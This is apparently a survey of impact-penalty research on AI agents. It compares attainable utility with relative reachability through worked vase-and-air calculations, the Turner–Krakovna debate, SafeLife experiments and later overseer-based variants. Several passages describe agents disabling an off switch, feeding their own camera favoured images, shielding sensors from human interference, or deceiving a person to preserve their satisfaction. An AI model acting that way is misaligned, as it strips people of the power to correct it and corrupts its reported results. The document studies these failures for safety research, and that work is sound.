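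Attainable utility passed all five of Turner and colleagues' gridworld tests, while relative reachability failed two. The failures came from relative reachability's baseline and from its ignoring gains. Turner and colleagues expect that it would also pass all five with their baseline and absolute differences. The tests are therefore not evidence that measuring impact with rewards works better than measuring it with states. The designers had already left the air out of the gridworlds, so a random reward for each state could depend only on things like the position of the box.

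### Turner's case against states

In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, a post from 2019, Turner says he had mistakenly replaced the question of which events have a large impact with an easier one about how different two states of the world are. He now asks why people find some events a big deal, such as losing their keys or failing a crucial exam, when these change very little physically. His answer is that an event matters to people when it changes their ability to get what they want.

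A commenter on the post gave an example that fits this theory. Somebody's pile of money moves from the moon to Alpha Centauri. The physical change is huge, but the owner can't spend the money in either place, so the move has hardly any impact.

Turner illustrated the disagreement between the two measures with a painted wall. A person in a room can have part of the wall painted yellow only now, and knows no way to remove the paint soon enough to matter. They can also wreck their surroundings at any time. Turner says the paint counts as the bigger impact under relative reachability, but that the wrecking is far worse by anyone's ordinary values.

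Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the room can be in order in ten ways and wrecked in ten ways, each with the wall plain or painted, for 40 states in all. If the person does nothing, they can still reach the 20 states with a plain wall, ten in order and ten wrecked. Painting the wall puts all 20 out of reach, so the penalty is 20/40, or 1/2. Wrecking the room puts only the ten orderly ones out of reach, so the penalty is 10/40, or 1/4.

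Like the air in the earlier example, the paint makes every state the person could otherwise have reached unreachable. Another researcher in the discussion pointed out that relative reachability can also avoid the mistake if the state records only selected features. Leaving out the colour of the wall gives a penalty of 0 for painting and 1/2 for wrecking. Turner's theory doesn't need anyone to leave the colour out, but only because it starts from what the person values.

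An agent that doesn't know those values can't apply the theory directly. Turner therefore distinguishes the theory, which explains why people find things impactful, from the method, which uses the agent's own ability to do well on the auxiliary functions as a stand-in. In the real world, he would define these functions over what the agent observes. The method then needs only a model that predicts those observations, while relative reachability needs a way to infer the state of the world from observations, a measure of how much two states differ, and a judgment of which states matter. Turner had himself raised the problem of entropy in 2018, but he wrote that it no longer worried him, because different arrangements of air molecules wouldn't by themselves change the behaviour of this version.

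His example was a reward that sums weighted pixels in the agent's camera image, where blue might have a positive weight and yellow a negative one. Even an agent with that reward can look at another part of the room after somebody paints the wall, so its attainable utility barely changes.

The same reasoning applies to a vase. Suppose the robot can choose among 99 views of the room and one view of the vase, and each view has a random reward between 0 and 1. While the vase is intact, the robot has 101 possible views, because it could also break the vase and look at the pieces. Breaking the vase leaves 100, so the best available reward falls on average from 101/102 to 100/101, a loss of about one part in 10,000. The change that removes the penalty for disturbing the air therefore also removes most of the penalty for breaking the vase.

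### Random rewards and the air

Krakovna objected in 2019 that attainable utility with random reward functions would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Turner asked her what this meant concretely, and whether it would happen if the only auxiliary function rewarded the agent for staying switched on. She answered that it wouldn't, because that function isn't random.

The vase-and-air example can illustrate her objection. A robot can do nothing, walk carefully, or walk through the vase, breaking it. After each choice, it can bring about any of L arrangements of the air, and these sets of arrangements don't overlap. The robot can break an intact vase later but can't mend a broken one, so it can reach 2L states after either of the first two choices and L states after the third.

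Let the value of a reward function be the highest reward in any state the robot can still reach. For large L, the table gives the average change in value compared with doing nothing, before scaling.

| Auxiliary reward functions | Careful walk | Walk through the vase |
|---|---|---|
| One that pays 1 for an intact vase | 0 | 1 |
| A random reward for "intact" and another for "broken" | 0 | 1/6 |
| A random reward for each of the 6L states | 1/(2L) | 5/(6L) |
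| The same, if the careful walk leaves only L/4 arrangements of air | 1.7/L | 5/(6L) |

In the first two rows, the reward doesn't depend on the air, so the robot gets no penalty for the careful walk. In the second row, the robot can choose the better of two random rewards while the vase is intact, which averages 2/3. If the vase breaks, only one reward is left, and its average is 1/2.

In the third row, the robot can choose among so many states that its best reward is close to 1 whatever it does. With n states to choose from, the best reward falls short of 1 by about 1/n on average. When one choice leaves a states and another leaves b different states, the two shortfalls differ on average by

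1/a + 1/b − 2/(a + b)

Setting a to 2L and b to 2L or L gives the figures in the table. If L is a million, the careful walk changes the value by 0.0000005 and the careless one by 0.0000008.

Krakovna is right that the air accounts for most of this. The careful walk incurs three-fifths of the penalty for breaking the vase, even though it leaves the vase intact. But this is better than relative reachability, which gave both walks a penalty of 1/3. With the earlier rewards of 9 for the careful walk and 10 for the careless one, the robot walks carefully if β is between about 3L and 18L, whereas under relative reachability no β made it do so.

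A designer who doesn't know L could hardly find that range. Turner and colleagues allow another way to scale the penalty, by dividing it by the penalty for some mild action. If the mild action is the careful walk, the two penalties become 1 and 5/3 for any large L, and the robot walks carefully when β is between 1.5 and 9.

The fourth row shows that this repair depends on how many states each walk leaves within reach. If the robot closes a window on its careful walk, its later movements can stir the air in only a quarter as many ways. It then has L/2 states to choose from, compared with L after breaking the vase. The careful walk now has about twice the penalty of the careless one, so the robot breaks the vase at any β that lets it walk at all. The ranking was correct before only because breaking the vase halved the number of reachable states, and halving the arrangements of air would have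 had exactly the same effect.

These figures are also averages over many random functions. A single random function gives the broken vase the larger penalty only 60% of the time.

### A penalty on power

Turner had another reason to expect random reward functions to work. Money, computing power and protection from being switched off help an agent with almost any goal, so an agent that acquires them raises its attainable utility for almost any reward function. Shah told Krakovna that the penalty does depend on the state, but that one can describe its main effects without mentioning states. The penalty discourages the agent from acquiring resources and from making irreversible changes that put many goals out of reach.

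This is why the formula counts gains as well as losses. A reward for staying switched on has nothing to do with air, and including it makes the formula penalize disabling the off switch. But comparing only the next step can understate the gain. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will shut down unless it disables a switch within two steps. The agent can wait one step and still disable the switch on the second, so disabling it at once changes the value of staying on by only 1. Compared with an actual shutdown, the change would be 250 when γ is 0.996. Their planning agents therefore simulate several steps of inaction after each action.

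A reward for staying on does not protect the vase, but Turner doesn't consider this a serious fault. He wants to prevent an agent from taking away people's power to correct it, and he suspects that the many vase examples in this literature, including his own, result from thinking about impact in the wrong way. When Armstrong raised the example of the bucket of water, Turner said that literal reversibility was beside the point.

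The argument about power has a problem when rewards are assigned at random to fine states. Suppose the robot in the example gains complete control, so that it can reach all 6L states and mend the vase at any time. Its best reward rises on average from 1 − 1/(2L) to 1 − 1/(6L), a gain of 1/(3L). The penalty for this is smaller than the 1/(2L) penalty for crossing the room. No amount of extra control could raise the average best reward by more than 1/(2L), because the robot could already reach a state with almost the maximum reward.

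Discounting would change the calculation, since a more powerful robot could reach its highest-reward state sooner. Auxiliary rewards that are hard to earn, such as one given only when a distant factory is running, would also change it. But such rewards must be chosen with some care, because assigning a random number to each state is unlikely to produce them.

If the rewards depend only on observations, the agent may also learn to feed its own camera any picture that a given reward function favours. It can then attain nearly the maximum reward under every function, regardless of what happens in the room. Turner accepts this and says that the penalty then directly measures the agent's power, meaning its ability to secure the picture each function favours. That penalty could discourage the agent from protecting its camera against interference by people, but it wouldn't discourage it from breaking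 the vase.

Another participant in the discussion doubted that any setting of β would give Turner what he wants. A heavy penalty would block most interesting plans, including useful ones, and a penalty light enough to permit the useful plans would probably permit catastrophic ones too.

### How far the answer is independent of the representation

Turner described his measure as independent of how the designer represents the world. Krakovna worked out a version of this claim that she could accept, in which a measure is independent if it gives the same answer under every representation compatible with people's true reward function. A representation is compatible if it distinguishes any two microstates that have different rewards under that function.

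The restriction to compatible representations is necessary because a representation that merges everything into a single state makes every penalty 0. Turner makes the same restriction in a note to his post, where he says that the list of things in the world can't be ridiculous and has to let you represent what you care about.

Even among compatible representations, the claim holds for some auxiliary functions and fails for others. In Krakovna's example, people want a vase in a room and don't mind whether it is green or blue. A function that rewards having a vase gives the same reward for either colour, so the penalty for breaking the vase stays the same if the designer adds colour to the representation. A random function drawn after that change will probably give different rewards for green and blue.

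Recording the vase's color increases the measured loss from breaking it, although nobody cares about the color. With only "intact" and "broken" in the representation, breaking the vase changes the value by 1/6 on average, as in the table. With "green", "blue" and "broken", and a robot that can repaint the vase at will, the best of three random rewards averages 3/4, so the loss rises to 1/4.

Relative reachability has the same weakness, since its value changes when one state splits into two. The remedy is also the same. A designer can measure whether the agent can reach any state in a set, such as all those with a vase of either colour. Krakovna concludes that both measures are independent of the representation if the designer defines them over the coarsest one compatible with the true reward. A designer who knows nothing about that reward cannot identify this representation.

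Turner proved that in a finite world without chance, the attainable utilities of all possible reward functions contain the same information as the map of which states lead to which. Both stay the same when states are renamed but change when states are split. Replacing states with every possible reward function therefore discards no detail about the air. Only a selected list of reward functions can discard that detail, and the person who selects the list decides what to leave out.

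One commenter on the 2019 post argued that a useful agent will ignore the air anyway, because moving a few molecules doesn't affect its reward, but neither does breaking a vase that is irrelevant to its task. Another noted that people's wishes concern things in their own picture of the world, and those things may not exist. Somebody who believes in ghosts may want them to be happy. An agent could preserve this person's expected satisfaction by keeping them deceived, and it is hard to say what else preserving it would mean. Turner agreed that the formal definitions weren't good enough to serve as an explicit goal.

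He doesn't think his method has to learn human values first. Another commenter suggested that slightly wrong auxiliary functions might do much less harm than a slightly wrong goal, since the agent never maximises them. Krakovna thought a designer might choose functions that cover a broad sample of what people care about and rely on generalisation for the rest. She thought this would probably be easier than learning human values in general, and she didn't expect chaos to be a problem if the designer could find such a set.

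### One number for a whole screen

Krakovna said in 2019 that the best way to find out whether such concerns were fatal was to try impact measures outside gridworlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) offered a place to do so, a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Wainwright and Eckersley thought both relative reachability and attainable utility needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds like SafeLife's.

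The agent earns reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones, and it can damage green patterns along the way. No cell comes to life or dies in the eight squares around the agent, so it can disturb a moving pattern just by walking up to it, much as the robot stirs the air.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested attainable utility in SafeLife. SafeLife has billions of states, too many for the agent to learn the value of a random reward on each, so the agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps and saved its screens. One neural network then learned to compress each screen into a single number, and a second learned to rebuild the screen from that number as well as possible. That number was the only auxiliary reward.

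The agent spent the next million steps learning how high it could raise the number. In the standard setting, it then trained on the task for 3.9 million steps, with a penalty for changing how high it could raise the number. The team measured side effects by comparing where the green cells were at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent.

For comparison, another agent's auxiliary reward was a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken screen, with no learned compression. The table compares both agents with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

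| Task | Reward with the learned number | Side effects with the learned number | Side effects with random pixel weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | Higher | 28% | Much less reduction |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% | About 100% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% | Slightly more than with the learned number |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% | 52% |

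The fourth task most resembles the problem of the air, because the yellow cells keep changing the grid whatever the agent does. The team also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. In the three tasks without random cells, that penalty worked well against side effects, though it usually reduced the reward. In the fourth, the agent with that penalty wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. The agent with the attainable utility penalty coped with the random cells and disturbed less than half as many green cells as the agent with no penalty.

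The figures come from the levels the agents trained on, and they varied between sets of levels. In a separate set of runs on the easy building task, the standard settings left just over half of the side effects rather than 28%, with 98% of the reward. The penalty may also have helped by making the task itself easier to learn. The team suspected this because the penalised agent sometimes learned faster than the unpenalised one.

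The network's training did not single out green cells, so the experiment does show that a penalty can protect something its designers care about without naming it. But the compression determined which changes could affect the penalty. The program first averaged neighbouring pixels and reduced the colours to brightness. The network then compressed each picture to one number, keeping the information that most helped to rebuild the picture. Two screens with the same number gave the same auxiliary reward, however different their green patterns were. Destroying a pattern that hardly affected the number could still change the penalty, but only if it changed how high the agent could push the number later.

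The random pixel weights used no learned compression, and they reduced side effects much less in two of the four tasks. They did well in the fourth, so the learned compression can't be the whole explanation. Compressing each screen into more numbers tended to increase the side effects, probably because the resulting rewards were harder to learn. Four or eight auxiliary rewards also worked less well than the team expected from the gridworlds. The team couldn't explain this, but hoped that a better understanding of what the learned values track would help.

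Wainwright and Eckersley had already reduced the world to cells of a few kinds, and the screens showed only those cells, so the air was never part of the test.

### Later versions

Recent work on attainable utility has mostly changed what the agent computes attainable utility over. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the values an agent estimates for situations it imagines, and compares them with the stepwise inaction baseline. Its penalty is meant to apply only to harmful changes, whereas Turner's also applies to gains.

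*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the auxiliary reward functions with scores from a group of overseers, which may be smaller language models or simple rules. Each overseer scores the agent's proposed action and a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing, and the penalty is the sum of the differences. An overseer might score whether a change to a program stays within the scope of the request. The positions of air molecules don't affect the penalty because the designer has chosen overseers that don't score them. This is practical for a system that edits software, but it doesn't test whether random rewards would also have excluded those positions.

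*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that attainable utility protects the agent's own options. It instead proposes rules about harm to whoever the agent cares for. Those rules also need a description of what counts as harm.

The agent's model of the world can also introduce distinctions that no designer chose. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* that measures of reachability and attainable utility assume a model that already contains the relevant people, options and consequences. They asked five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to write such models for nine small games. Of 135 attempts, 134 ran and passed checks for internal consistency, but only 28 of those exactly matched the structure of a reference model over the first three steps. The main error was adding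 structure that the reference didn't contain.

An exact match is a strict standard, because a model can score lower in the comparison for splitting one state into two, even if it predicts the game equally well. Such a split may be harmless for a planner that only has to win the game, but it can change the result of a penalty with random rewards, as recording the colour of the vase did.
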